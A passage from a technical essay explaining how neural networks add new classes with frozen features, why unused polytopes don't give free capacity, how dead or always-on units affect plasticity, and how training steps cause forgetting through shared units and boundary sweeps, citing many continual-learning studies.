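One variant describes a new class by its distances to the most similar old classes, much as a person might describe an okapi as close to a giraffe and fairly close to a zebra. This raised accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 69.5 to 71.3% with one example per class, but lowered it from 86.8 to 85.4% with five. Comparing with old classes seems to help mainly when the new class has very few examples.

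In these tests the old classes were never possible answers, so we can't learn from the results how many photographs of old classes the network would mistakenly assign to a new one. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Progressive Voronoi Diagram Subdivision Enables Accurate Data-Free Class-Incremental Learning*. They trained a network on about half the classes of an image collection, froze it, and added the remaining classes in 5, 10 or 20 phases without keeping any old photographs. After each phase the network had to choose among all the classes so far.

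The plain version, with one mean per class, ended at 56.1% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, whether the new classes came in 5 phases or 10. This is expected from the geometry, since the final set of means doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. PASS, a leading method that kept training the network, fell from 55.8% with 5 phases to 49.1% with 10. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the plain version did worse than PASS with 5 phases (38.3% against 41.9%) and with 10, but better with 20.

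The best versions scored far higher, with 74.4% on CIFAR-100, 72.3% on TinyImageNet and 83.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But much of this gain came from running the network on four rotations of each test photograph and combining its predictions. This also helped when the network trained on all the classes at once, so the benefit isn't specific to adding classes.

Comparing the frozen network with one trained on every class from the start, using class means for both, gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by freezing. With plain class means, the network trained on every class scored 64.2% on CIFAR-100, 47.6% on TinyImageNet and 78.5% on the ImageNet subset. The frozen network scored 8, 9 and 23 points lower. Its features could still separate the new classes, but less well than features trained on those classes.

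Ma and colleagues explain the method's resistance to forgetting by locality, meaning that a new centre changes only the cells next to it. Their drawings show this clearly in two dimensions, but locality offers much less protection in high dimensions. Their network's last activation space has 512 dimensions, and with only 100 classes, nearly any choice of centres gives a diagram in which every cell touches every other, so a new cell can take space from all of them. A distant class is protected because its photographs don't land in the new cell, and that depends on the activations, not on which cells are neighbours.

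The guarantee about old classes also requires each class's score to be independent of the other classes. One of the pooled versions breaks this condition by taking a vote over 16 separate predictions. Suppose a photograph gets nine votes for giraffe and seven for zebra, and a new okapi class then takes four of the giraffe votes. Giraffe now has only five, so the answer changes to zebra, although neither old centre has moved. Another version adds up the distances for each class instead of counting votes, so the guarantee holds.

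### Larger pretrained networks

Recent methods usually start from large networks that others have trained. In *TAP*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a pair of networks that maps pictures and descriptions into a common space. They froze both networks and added the classes of nine image collections in ten equal batches, again without keeping old photographs. The table gives the percentage of test photographs from six of the collections that each method labelled correctly after the last batch.

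| Collection | Class names only | Class means | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71 | 77 | 84 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and the like) | 77 | 75 | 83 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 64 | 78 | 83 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 68 | 86 | 99 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 26 | 40 | 49 |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 18 | 48 | 65 |

TAP combines the class descriptions with an estimate of how each class's activations spread around their mean. It had the best result on all nine collections, ahead of four methods that adapt CLIP to the new classes. Training it on ImageNet-R took 161 seconds, compared with 2,410 for one of those methods.

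The boundaries between cells are curved if each class has its own pattern of spread, but if all classes share one pattern, they are flat and the cells form a power diagram. On ImageNet-R, the shared pattern gave an average accuracy of 85.2% over the ten stages, before the descriptions were used. Separate patterns gave only 78.7%, because there were too few photographs to estimate each one well. The best mixture of the two gave 86.6%, so keeping the boundaries flat lowered accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

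These results are weaker evidence about new concepts than they appear, because CLIP can already recognise 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs from the names of their classes (first column). The frozen network therefore already represents many of the classes, and only the decision layer has to learn them.

Several current methods also break the condition that the old weights stay fixed. TAP recalculates the shared spread after each batch, which can move the boundaries between old classes. *SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in classifiers that use ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. The formula for the weights divides by the total activity of all examples so far along each direction, plus the penalty. If old examples contribute 9 along some direction and the penalty is 1, new examples that add 10 raise the divisor from 10 to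 20 and halve every old class's weight along that direction. Weights don't change along directions where the new examples have no activity. The ranking of old classes can therefore change even though their examples aren't used again.

To prevent this, Hartley and colleagues' method, SPARCL, freezes the old weights along the most active directions. With a frozen vision transformer, SPARCL averaged 94.5% accuracy over ten stages on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.1% for the basic ridge method and 94.2% for RanPAC, which first passes the features through a random expansion. Some of the improvement over the basic method may come from extra random features, which SPARCL can also add. Changes to the old weights are also not always harmful, since ridge regression would arrive at the same changed weights if it had all the data at once.

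In practice, a classifier does mislabel some photographs of old classes after new classes are added. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports that RanPAC's accuracy on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 fell by 7.3 points as the other 90 were added, the smallest drop among the methods compared on that dataset. Some loss is expected because the classifier has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten.

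### Why is there room for a class the network never saw?

A frozen network can have room for a new concept partly because its last activation space has more dimensions than it needs to rank the old classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 numbers in that space, the differences between the classes' weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions. An activation can move in the remaining 1,049 or more without changing the order of the old classes, and a new output can respond to that movement. This helps only if okapi photographs differ from the others along those dimensions. Having spare dimensions doesn't guarantee that, since the same network with random weights has just as many.

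In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tested a network of this size, ResNet50. It had been trained on 1,000 kinds of object, and they tested it on 1,000 others, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new concepts, they averaged the network's activations for a few photographs of each and assigned test photographs to the nearer average. Accuracy was 98.6% with five photographs of each concept and 92.0% with one, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure gave about 56% with an untrained ResNet50 and about 66% on raw pixels, so the higher accuracy comes from training on other concepts.

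Their explanation doesn't mention polytopes. It treats the activations of each concept as a cloud, and predicts the error from the size, dimension and separation of the two clouds. For test photographs of concept a, with m examples of each concept, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

SNR = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D_a m) + V_b/m + V_a)

R_a and R_b are the typical distances of activations in clouds a and b from their cloud's centre, and S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a². D_a is roughly the number of dimensions in which cloud a varies. V_a and V_b measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres. The formula keeps only the largest terms of a longer one.

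The error falls when the clouds are further apart, and also when they vary in more dimensions. Suppose the clouds have equal size, S is 0.5, there is one example of each, and neither cloud varies along the line between the centres. If cloud a varies in 5 dimensions, the SNR is about 0.56 and the error about 29%. If it varies in 35, the SNR is about 1.48 and the error about 7%. With few dimensions, a test photograph may by chance lie far from the example of its own concept and close to the other one, but these chance variations average out as the number of dimensions grows. In ResNet50 the clouds varied in about 35 of the 2,048 available dimensions, which leaves many directions in which two concepts can differ without either varying much.

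The term with R_b²/R_a² explains an asymmetry in the results. With one example each, the network recognised 87% of prairie gentians when the alternative was plumbago, another flower, but only 44% of plumbagos when the alternative was prairie gentian. The average of a few examples from a large cloud tends to lie far from everything, including other members of the cloud, so too many photographs are assigned to the class with the smaller cloud. Sampling error adds R²/m to the expected squared distance from a photograph to a class average, and a power diagram can cancel this by giving that class's cell a weight of R²/m. One example isn't enough to estimate R, but the developer could use a value from similar old classes. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people may do something like this with concepts they already know.

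The predictions matched the measured errors closely across the pairs of concepts. They also worked for recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex, even though these neurons have no exact polytopes. Clouds for new concepts had nearly the same geometry as clouds for trained ones, and performance on new concepts improved steadily as the network trained on more kinds of object. This agrees with a 2023 test by Ma and colleagues, in which their method led PASS by 17.8 points when the frozen network had trained on 40 classes, but by only 1.6 when it had trained on 10.

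The same approach works without photographs of the new concept. Sorscher and colleagues fitted a rotation, shift and rescaling that mapped a language model's representations of concept names to the image network's centres for familiar concepts. They then used this map to predict centres for new concepts from their names. These centres separated pairs of new concepts with 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than centres based on one photograph of each concept. Someone who had fitted such a map to the familiar animals could therefore add an output for the okapi using only its name.

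The property that matters most can differ between the brain and artificial networks. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that differences in accuracy between areas of visual cortex came mainly from the distance between centres, while differences in accuracy between the layers of most artificial networks came mainly from dimension.

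This account is better than polytopes for predicting whether an okapi output will work. A developer can measure the clouds from a few photographs and calculate an error rate. Nobody has shown that counting the boundaries between okapis and giraffes would improve the prediction. However, the main tests of the account used pairs of new concepts with equally many examples, whereas here the classifier has to distinguish the okapi from every old animal at once. A version of the theory does cover more than two concepts. The power diagram also shows exactly which old photographs the classifier loses, and the polytopes of the earlier layers describe differences between photographs that never reach the decision layer.

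### When old and new land in the same place

In the toy network, every input with x₁ and x₂ both negative lies in polytope 000 and has the activation (0, 0, 0). Any output added to that layer therefore has the same value for (−1, −1) and (−5, −0.2). Folding also removes differences between inputs. If a later layer receives only f, it receives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Within a polytope, the frozen layers compute an affine map Ax + c, so two inputs there have the same activation exactly when A(x − x′) = 0. The rank of A can't exceed the number of units that are on in any one layer. If a network takes images of 784 pixels and some layer has only 50 units on, there are at least 734 independent ways to change the image without changing the activation, as long as the image stays inside the polytope. Most of these lost differences are probably harmless, since a classifier should ignore irrelevant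 detail. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the old classes used in training. If leg stripes never helped to separate the old animals, the frozen layers may have discarded them.

If okapi and giraffe photographs have the same distribution of activations, any cell that contains 80% of the okapis also contains 80% of the giraffes. Changing the bias only changes the percentage. The power diagram doesn't separate them either. If the okapi output has the same weights w as the giraffe output, it takes the whole giraffe cell when its bias is higher, and its own cell is empty when its bias is lower.

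Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the classes' activations overlap. On the aircraft models, class means reached 48%, while TAP reached 65% using the same frozen image activations and some help from the descriptions. So at least part of the error with class means came from how that method drew the cells. Sorscher and colleagues point out that if the clouds vary a lot along the line between their centres, class means leave some error however many examples there are, even where another flat boundary would separate the clouds perfectly. Testing for overlap would require fitting the best possible classifier to plenty of activations and measuring the remaining error.

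A difference that the last layer has lost may still exist in an earlier one. In the 2023 work, Ma and colleagues also used activations from the third of the network's four blocks together with the last. This raised the final accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 78.6 to 83.8% in one version, but lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.0 to 61.1% in another. If no frozen layer separates okapis from giraffes in a way that a new output can use, the developer has to change the earlier layers' weights.

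## Learning a concept by changing the weights

If no frozen layer separates okapis from giraffes, training has to change the weights that produce the activations. A large network might seem to have plenty of room for this, by the following argument:

1. A network has a vast number of polytopes.
2. Photographs of a new kind of animal fall into polytopes that the old photographs don't use.
3. Training can change the affine maps in those polytopes without disturbing the others.
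4. So the network has room for new concepts.

The first statement is true. A single layer of 1,000 units with 100 inputs divides its input space into about 7 × 10¹³⁹ polytopes if its boundaries are in general position.

The second is usually true as well, but it is less informative than it seems. Nearly all the polytopes of a large network contain no training data, so a new photograph of a giraffe will probably also land in an unused one. A good classifier still labels the photograph correctly, because training on other photographs has already shaped the map in that polytope.

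The third statement is false. With one output, the network of 1,000 units has 100,000 incoming weights, 1,000 biases, 1,000 outgoing weights and one output bias, a total of 102,001 parameters. An affine map of 100 inputs takes 101 numbers to specify, so the parameters can set the maps of at most 1,009 polytopes independently, out of more than 10¹³⁹. The dependence between maps is also useful, because without it, training on one giraffe photograph would not improve the network's output on another unless both were in the same polytope.

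More parameters would not remove the dependence, because the maps must also join without gaps. Balestriero and colleagues call them "highly coupled" for this reason. In the toy network, the maps of the triangle's three neighbours fix its output at x₁ along the bottom side, x₂ along the left and 1 along the slanting side. The only affine map with these values is x₁ + x₂, which the triangle already has. The same holds for any polytope with two sides that aren't parallel, since the values of an affine map on both sides determine it everywhere. Training can't change the map in such a polytope unless it also changes a neighbour's map, moves a boundary or adds one.

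So the conclusion doesn't follow, although it may still be true. Networks often learn new concepts when training continues, but not because of the number of unused polytopes.

### What a training step changes

Even an untrained network has many polytopes. Humayun and colleagues counted 132,000 in a flat slice through the input space of a single layer with 1,000 units, 8,002 inputs and random weights. Since these polytopes exist before training, learning must consist of changes to their boundaries and to the maps within them.

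Changing the outgoing weights of the last ReLU layer changes the maps but doesn't move the boundaries between polytopes. Suppose the toy network, which outputs −4 at (3, 3), has to learn to output 0 there. One gradient step on its three outgoing weights, just large enough to remove the error, changes them from (1, 1, −2) to about (1.28, 1.28, −1.53). This changes the map in every polytope except 000. At (0.2, 0.3), inside the triangle, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.64, although the only training example was in another polytope.

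Changing a unit's incoming weights or bias moves its boundary and also changes the maps. If the bias of h₃ goes from −1 to −0.5, the slanting line moves closer to the origin, and the map in polytope 111 changes from 2 − x₁ − x₂ to 1 − x₁ − x₂. The output therefore falls by 1 at every point in that polytope beyond the old line, however far the point is from the line.

*Max-Affine Spline Insights Into Deep Network Pruning* (You, Balestriero and colleagues, 2021) found that the partitions of the input space in image classifiers settled early in training. Much of the later improvement probably came from changes to the maps. However, the late migration of boundaries described earlier shows that a partition can start moving again if training continues for long enough.

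### Adding a unit

A third possibility is to give the network more units. We can add h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) to the toy network, with an outgoing weight of zero. Its boundary crosses the three old ones and cuts four polytopes in two, raising the number of codes from seven to 11. The new boundary is only a potential one, because the maps on its two sides differ by u vᵀ and the outgoing weight u is zero, so the output is the same as before at every input.

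The new unit h₄ starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so its boundary has no effect on the network's output until training changes that weight. The gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, so an example that switches h₄ on, and on which the network makes an error, will normally move the weight away from zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, so the boundary can't start to move until the second training step. If no example ever switches h₄ on, both gradients stay at zero and the unit remains useless. *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025) gives the tendency of new units to remain inactive as one reason why growing networks often fail to use them.

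Adding a unit for a new concept can also change the network's output for old ones. Once the unit's outgoing weight is no longer zero, it changes the output on the whole side of its boundary where it is on. With one input, three units can confine a change to an interval. For example, max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is zero outside the interval from 0 to 2. With two or more inputs, confining a change to a bounded region takes a second layer. No number of units in a single layer can do it, because each unit's crease runs the full length of its boundary.

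Several methods add parts to a network without changing the function it computes at the moment of growth. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) sorts them by how they do this. Some multiply the new part's output by a number that starts at zero, and others set its outgoing weights to zero. A third group copies existing units and reduces the outgoing weights so that the copies together contribute what the original did.

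Copying a unit doesn't by itself give the network a new boundary. If two copies of h₃, each with an outgoing weight of −1, replace the original with its weight of −2, their boundaries coincide. Both copies then get the same gradient from every example, so they stay identical. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and confirms it by enlarging trained networks. In the paper's fully connected networks, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size in a single step was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, also separated them. In vision transformers, small perturbations separated the copies only slightly.

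In *NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026), new units start with zero outgoing weights and random, mutually perpendicular incoming ones. The method adds units to a layer only when the activities of its existing units have become nearly independent and most of its weights matter for the tasks learned so far. On a sequence of ten tasks made from images of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently, the growing network ended with an average accuracy of 79.4% and about 49,000 parameters, compared with 73.3% for a fixed network with 55,000. On sequences of rotated digits, the two were equally accurate, but the growing network was smaller.

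The networks also grew in the layers where one would expect. With shuffled pixels, the first layer went from about 32 units to 60 while the second hardly changed, since each shuffle requires new boundaries in the space of pixels. When each task was a different pair of ordinary digits, the second layer grew more. In a sequence of 50 shuffles, the growing network overtook a fixed one that had the same final size from the start, but still ended at only about 48% accuracy. These accuracies average over old and new tasks, and all the networks had a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from learning new tasks better. Researchers also dispute whether continual learning needs growth, because a fixed network that keeps training on old data can also limit forgetting.

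### When boundaries leave the data

A network of fixed size can run short of useful boundaries. Researchers call a unit dead if it is off for every training example, which means its boundary doesn't pass between any of them. Its output is always zero, and neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights get a gradient. Gradient descent can't reactivate it unless the data change or earlier layers shift its inputs.

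*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) explains one way this happens. A layer's inputs can be pictured as a cloud of points. The offset is the distance from zero to the cloud's centre, divided by the cloud's spread. When the offset is large, the cloud is small compared with its distance from zero, and most randomly placed boundaries miss it. Norton studied programs that learn to play Atari video games using early layers with frozen random weights. In Pong, where most of the screen never changes, the median offset was 27.5. For a unit with random weights and no bias, the weighted sum of the inputs at the centre of such a cloud is typically 27 times its variation from screen to screen, so about nine boundaries in ten would miss nearly all the screens.

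Subtracting the average screen from every screen moved the cloud back towards zero. In the first trained layer, 59 to 63 of the 64 units then stayed alive, compared with 3 to 6 before. All the programs reached a score of 18 (out of 21) within 5 million steps, while none had done so in 50 million steps on the unaltered screens. Few live units seem to go with slow learning in Pong, but they don't rule out good performance, since one program in earlier, much longer runs reached expert play with only three. In another game, Breakout, subtracting the average screen also kept more units alive but didn't clearly improve the scores.

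The best-known evidence that this matters for new concepts is an experiment by Dohare and colleagues, which trained networks to distinguish one pair of ImageNet classes after another. By the 2,000th pair, deep networks did little better than a linear network, or worse. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and was tested on 200 others. The pairs were equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. The experiment reset the decision layer before each task. A linear network has no other layers, so it started afresh every time and could not get worse at learning. It also has no ReLU units to create boundaries, so by the 2,000th pair the deep networks had lost most or all of whatever advantage their boundaries had given them.

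To find out why, Dohare and colleagues examined networks with three layers of 2,000 units each during a sequence of 800 tasks with shuffled digits. Up to 25% of the units died, the weights grew, and the units' activities became more redundant. About 4,500 live units remained, which should be plenty for handwritten digits, so a shortage of units was probably not the whole problem.

One remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing units that contribute little. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often it gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This removes a boundary that hardly affected the output and places a new one elsewhere, which has no effect until the outgoing weights move away from zero. A new unit is exempt from replacement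 for a while because its score starts at zero. In the experiment that added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time, the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 training steps. Almost no units died, and the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch.

This success doesn't prove that dead units caused the loss of plasticity, because the method also replaces live units that have little effect. A penalty on large weights alone kept networks improving over at least 5,000 pairs of ImageNet classes. With shuffled digits, the same penalty reduced the loss of plasticity even though the share of dead units kept rising.

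*Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, by Kong and Sutton (2026), separates the effect of dead units from the effect of adding new ones. The networks started with no hidden units and gained one random unit per task over a long sequence of shuffled-digit tasks. When all the weights could change, the networks kept learning well, even though the share of dead units rose throughout. When the incoming weights of older units were frozen, the networks lost plasticity. Removing units that appeared to be dead before each task kept the network small without hurting its learning much. Continued learning seems to depend on whether enough boundaries can still move among the data, and a growing number of dead units does no harm if new ones keep arriving.

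### Units that are always on

A unit that is on for every example also puts no boundary between them. Gradients still reach it, but it acts as an affine function on the data. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that such units accumulate right after a change of task, and suggested that too many of them make the network less able to represent complicated functions.

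Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, treat dead and always-on units as two forms of the same problem. They define plasticity through the effective number of polytopes that the data use:

effective number = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of inputs with spline code s. If four codes are equally common, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. A unit that is on for half the inputs adds at most one bit to H, while one that is on for 1% or 99% of them adds at most 0.08. Ten independent units, each on for half the inputs, therefore give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 effective polytopes, while ten independent units, each on for 1%, give fewer than two.

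They then controlled how often each unit was on. After every batch, their method slightly shifts the threshold of any unit that has recently been on for less than 49% or more than 51% of the inputs, which moves each boundary until half the data is on either side. For pairs of ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point in networks that already used batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, which had prevented most of the loss. On CIFAR-100, the networks did better than ones trained from scratch on the same classes. Networks with smooth GELU units also improved, but less on the ImageNet pairs.

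This is the most direct evidence that the position of boundaries relative to the data affects learning, because the experiment moved the boundaries on purpose. It is weaker evidence that the effective number of polytopes affects learning. That number can't exceed the number of images, and a network with thousands of units could reach this limit even if many of them were dead. Robine and colleagues also computed only an upper bound on H, from how often each unit was on and how strongly pairs of units were related. Their results support keeping units balanced, but they don't show that a network learns better because its data occupy more polytopes.

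### What the polytopes leave out

Two networks can have exactly the same polytopes and maps and still learn at different speeds. Rescaling a unit leaves both the polytopes and the maps unchanged. For example, suppose we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h₃ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The gradient for the incoming weights becomes 10 times smaller, and those weights are 10 times larger, so one step of plain gradient descent moves the boundary about 100 times less.

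A similar effect occurs in networks with normalisation layers. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that scaling up the weights before such a layer leaves the function unchanged but shrinks the gradients. Weights tend to grow during training, so learning gradually slows. Methods that keep weights small may help for this reason, regardless of their effect on the boundaries. However, large weights aren't a reliable sign of lost plasticity. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Robine and colleagues, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights, because the penalty kept shrinking weights that no longer received gradients.

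A network can also lose plasticity because it has to output large numbers. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random values plus a constant for images of digits. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned a new set of random values. The networks had come to represent the constant along one direction in activation space, and their activations were much larger along it than along any other. This can happen without any boundary moving away from the data. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network failed to learn a new task, the loss no longer curved meaningfully along most of the directions in weight space where it once had, and gradient descent no longer worked well. Dead units could contribute to this flattening, since the loss doesn't depend on their incoming weights, but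 counting boundaries would miss other causes.

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) had already tested the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the redundancy of activations as single explanations for plasticity loss, with largely negative results. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. After each round, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, but the larger ones did so later. According to their fitted curve, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task aren't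 necessary for the decline.

These models use GELU units, which can become nearly inactive but are never exactly dead. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and it kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese after its share of nearly inactive units had stopped rising.

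## What the picture predicts about forgetting

A training step on an okapi photograph changes weights that the network also uses for giraffes. We can calculate how much the step changes the output for a particular giraffe photograph, and the amount depends on which units are on for both photographs.

### One step on a new input

Take a network with one hidden layer, one output and no output bias, such as the toy network. Its output is

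f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + …, where h_j(x) = max(0, w_j·x + b_j)

If the output f(x′) at a new input x′ is too low by e and the loss is e²/2, a gradient step with learning rate η changes each parameter by ηe times the rate at which f(x′) changes with that parameter. For a unit that is on at x′, this rate is h_j(x′) for its outgoing weight, v_j x′ for its incoming weights and v_j for its bias. For a unit that is off at x′, all these rates are zero, so the step does not change its weights or bias.

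At an old input x, a unit that is off passes nothing on to the output. Only the units that are on at both inputs matter, and for a small step

change in f(x) ≈ ηe × Σ [v_j²(x·x′ + 1) + h_j(x)h_j(x′)]

where the sum runs over those shared units. The part with v_j² comes from the incoming weights and the bias, and the other part from the outgoing weight. If the two inputs share no unit, the change is zero to first order, meaning that any change that remains comes from effects the formula leaves out.

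In the toy network, only h₁ is on at the old input a = (0.5, −1), and f(a) is 0.5. Each row of the table gives the result of one training step on a different new input, starting from the original network each time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1.

| New input | Units shared with a | Sum | f(a) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | h₁ | 1.00 | 0.603 |
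| (0.3, 1.3) | h₁ | 0 | 0.4996 |
| (0.3, 2) | h₁ | −0.70 | 0.427 |

For (0.3, 0.3), the product x·x′ is 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15, so the sum is 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.00. The formula predicts a rise of 0.1, and the actual rise is slightly larger because the incoming and outgoing weights change together. For (0.3, 1.3), the step increases f(a) by raising the bias and outgoing weight of h₁. But it also gives h₁ a positive weight on the second coordinate, and because that coordinate is negative at a, this lowers f(a) by almost the same amount. For (0.3, 2), the step raises the output at the new input and lowers it at the old one. A first-order change therefore requires a shared unit, but a shared unit doesn't guarantee a change or determine its direction.

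The rule doesn't hold for a network with an output bias. If the toy network had one, each of these steps would raise the bias by 0.1, which would raise the output at every input, regardless of the codes.

The network's outputs can also change without forgetting, because a giraffe photograph keeps its label as long as the giraffe score stays highest. *Keep Moving* (2023) describes this in activation space, where a change can affect the decision between old classes only if part of it is perpendicular to the border between them. With the usual loss for classifiers, the error of the giraffe output on an okapi photograph is minus the probability that the network gave to "giraffe". Training on okapis therefore tends to lower the giraffe score for photographs that share units with the okapi photographs, most strongly while the network still mistakes okapis for giraffes.

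### When a boundary sweeps across an old input

The step on (0.3, 0.3) also changes the output at an input that shares no active units with it. At c = (−0.05, −0.05), all three units are off and f is 0. The step raises the biases of h₁ and h₂ from 0 to 0.1, which moves their boundaries past c. Both units now output about 0.047 at c, its code changes from 000 to 110, and f(c) rises to about 0.097.

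A network can forget in two ways. Interference through shared units changes the affine map at an old input without changing the input's code. In a boundary sweep, a boundary crosses the old input and gives it a new code. A sweep can also lead to interference, since c now shares two units with (0.3, 0.3) and the next training step on (0.3, 0.3) will change f(c) to first order.

A shorter step would not have changed the code of c. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives the limit for a change in one layer's weights. For each unit and each old input, the size of the unit's weighted sum is divided by the amount the full step would change it. The smallest ratio is the fraction of the step that is certain to change no code. For c the ratio is 0.05/0.097, so a step about half as long would have been safe. In Störk's tests on ReLU networks, a quadratic formula for the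 old task's loss was exact up to this limit, apart from rounding, and broke down at about 1.4 times the limit on average. The formula may stay accurate slightly beyond the limit because a unit that has just switched on outputs almost nothing.

### From three units to thousands

In a deeper network, every layer contributes to the change:

change in f(x) ≈ ηe × Σ over layers [δ(x)·δ(x′)] × [h(x)·h(x′) + 1]

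h lists the values entering the layer, and δ lists how strongly the network's output depends on each weighted sum in the layer, which is zero for a unit that is off. The 1 comes from the biases, so it is missing for the output layer if that layer has no bias. The total is certain to be zero only if no hidden unit in any layer is on for both inputs. If the inputs share no active units in one layer but share some in the next, the biases of that next layer still transmit a change.

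Convolutional layers weaken the rule further. They apply the same weights at every position in the image, so a training step on a photograph of an okapi with stripes in the lower left can change the response to a zebra with stripes in the upper right. This can happen whenever both photographs activate the same filter somewhere, even if their codes share no active units.

With these qualifications, the picture predicts that training on okapi photographs should change the outputs most for old photographs that turn on many of the same strongly weighted units. It also predicts that networks in which few units are on at once should forget less. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each is on for a random half of inputs. Two inputs then share 250 active units on average, and the chance that they share none is about 10⁻¹²⁵. If each unit is on for only 1% of inputs, two inputs share 0.1 active units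 on average and have a 90% chance of sharing none. In the previous section, however, keeping each unit on for about half the inputs helped networks learn new tasks, so the balance that preserves plasticity may also increase interference.

Widening a layer should reduce sweeps but not interference. A wider layer has more shared units, but it also needs a smaller step to correct the same error. Interference depends on the sum for the old and new inputs divided by the sum for the new input with itself. For a and (0.3, 0.3) this is 1.00/2.54, so correcting an error of 1 at the new input would move f(a) by about 0.39, to first order. Adding similar units increases both sums in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. But each unit has to move less, so boundaries should sweep across fewer old inputs relative to the number of units.

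Forgetting should be harder to predict in deeper networks. Changing an early layer shifts the inputs to every later layer, so examples of old concepts can cross a later layer's boundaries even if those boundaries haven't moved in that layer's activation space.

### Does overlap predict forgetting?

Robert French argued in 1991 that networks forget because different inputs activate the same units, and he proposed measuring this overlap. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) tested a modern version of the measure. It multiplies each unit's activations for two examples and averages the products over the units, which gives the h_j(x)h_j(x′) part of the formula divided by the number of units.

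Ashley and colleagues trained networks on one subtask at a time: telling apart two handwritten digits, then two others, then the first two again, and so on. Each phase ended when the running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. They compared plain gradient descent with three variants, including RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Networks trained with RMSProp kept far more accuracy on the first two digits than the others, although they had the second-highest activation overlap. Those trained with plain gradient descent, or with its momentum variant, had very little overlap and forgot more. The researchers concluded that activation overlap alone cannot explain forgetting.

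This result counts against French's claim more than against the formula, because their measure leaves out v_j² and the size and sign of the errors, and RMSProp doesn't take the kind of step the formula assumes. They also tried a second measure, pairwise interference, which is the actual change in the loss on one example after a step on another. It agreed better with how much the networks forgot and how quickly they relearned. So the combined effect seems worth measuring, but the amount of overlap alone is a poor guide.

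No published experiment seems to compare the spline codes of old and new inputs and then check which old inputs the network forgets. The nearest equivalent is for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which each connection applies its own learned curve. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures how much the ranges where a curve is nonzero overlap between two tasks, and derives bounds on forgetting from this overlap. The predictions for ReLU networks must therefore rely on less direct evidence.

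### Similar tasks and conflicting ones

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) describes two experiments on small photographs that gave opposite answers to whether a network forgets more when new concepts resemble old ones. In one, a network that had learned to tell two objects apart forgot less after learning another pair of objects than after learning a pair of animals. In the other, a network first learned two animals and two objects together, and after training on a new pair of objects, it forgot the old objects more than the old animals.

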